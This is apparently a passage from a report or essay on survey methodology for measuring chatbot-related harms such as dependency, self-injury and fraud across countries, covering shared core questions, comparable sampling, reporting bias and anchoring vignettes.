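Countries could share a core set of questions without running identical surveys. In the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, which American states run with the CDC, every state asks the same core questions and can add optional modules and questions of its own. The core of an international version could cover chatbot use, failed attempts to cut down on it, conversations about suicide and money lost to fraud. Countries with larger budgets could add modules on particular harms.

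Besides translating the core questions, every country would have to cover the same ages and 12 months, and use random samples. Each would publish its rates for both the whole population and chatbot users, because a country could have a low overall rate simply because few people use chatbots. The examples in the questions would have to differ between countries, since a list headed by ChatGPT would make little sense in China. Researchers would also have to repeat the cognitive interviews in each language.

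Even then, people in some countries will be less willing to admit to a harm. Suppose 1% of people in each of two countries have injured themselves after talking to a chatbot. If 90% of them say so in one country and 45% in the other, the harm will look twice as common in the first. Changes over time are safer to compare, as long as people's willingness to admit to the harm stays the same in each country.

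For dependency, researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a man who has tried three times to stop talking to a chatbot at night. If respondents in one country rate his problem as mild and those in another as severe, the researchers can adjust people's ratings of their own problems to account for the difference.
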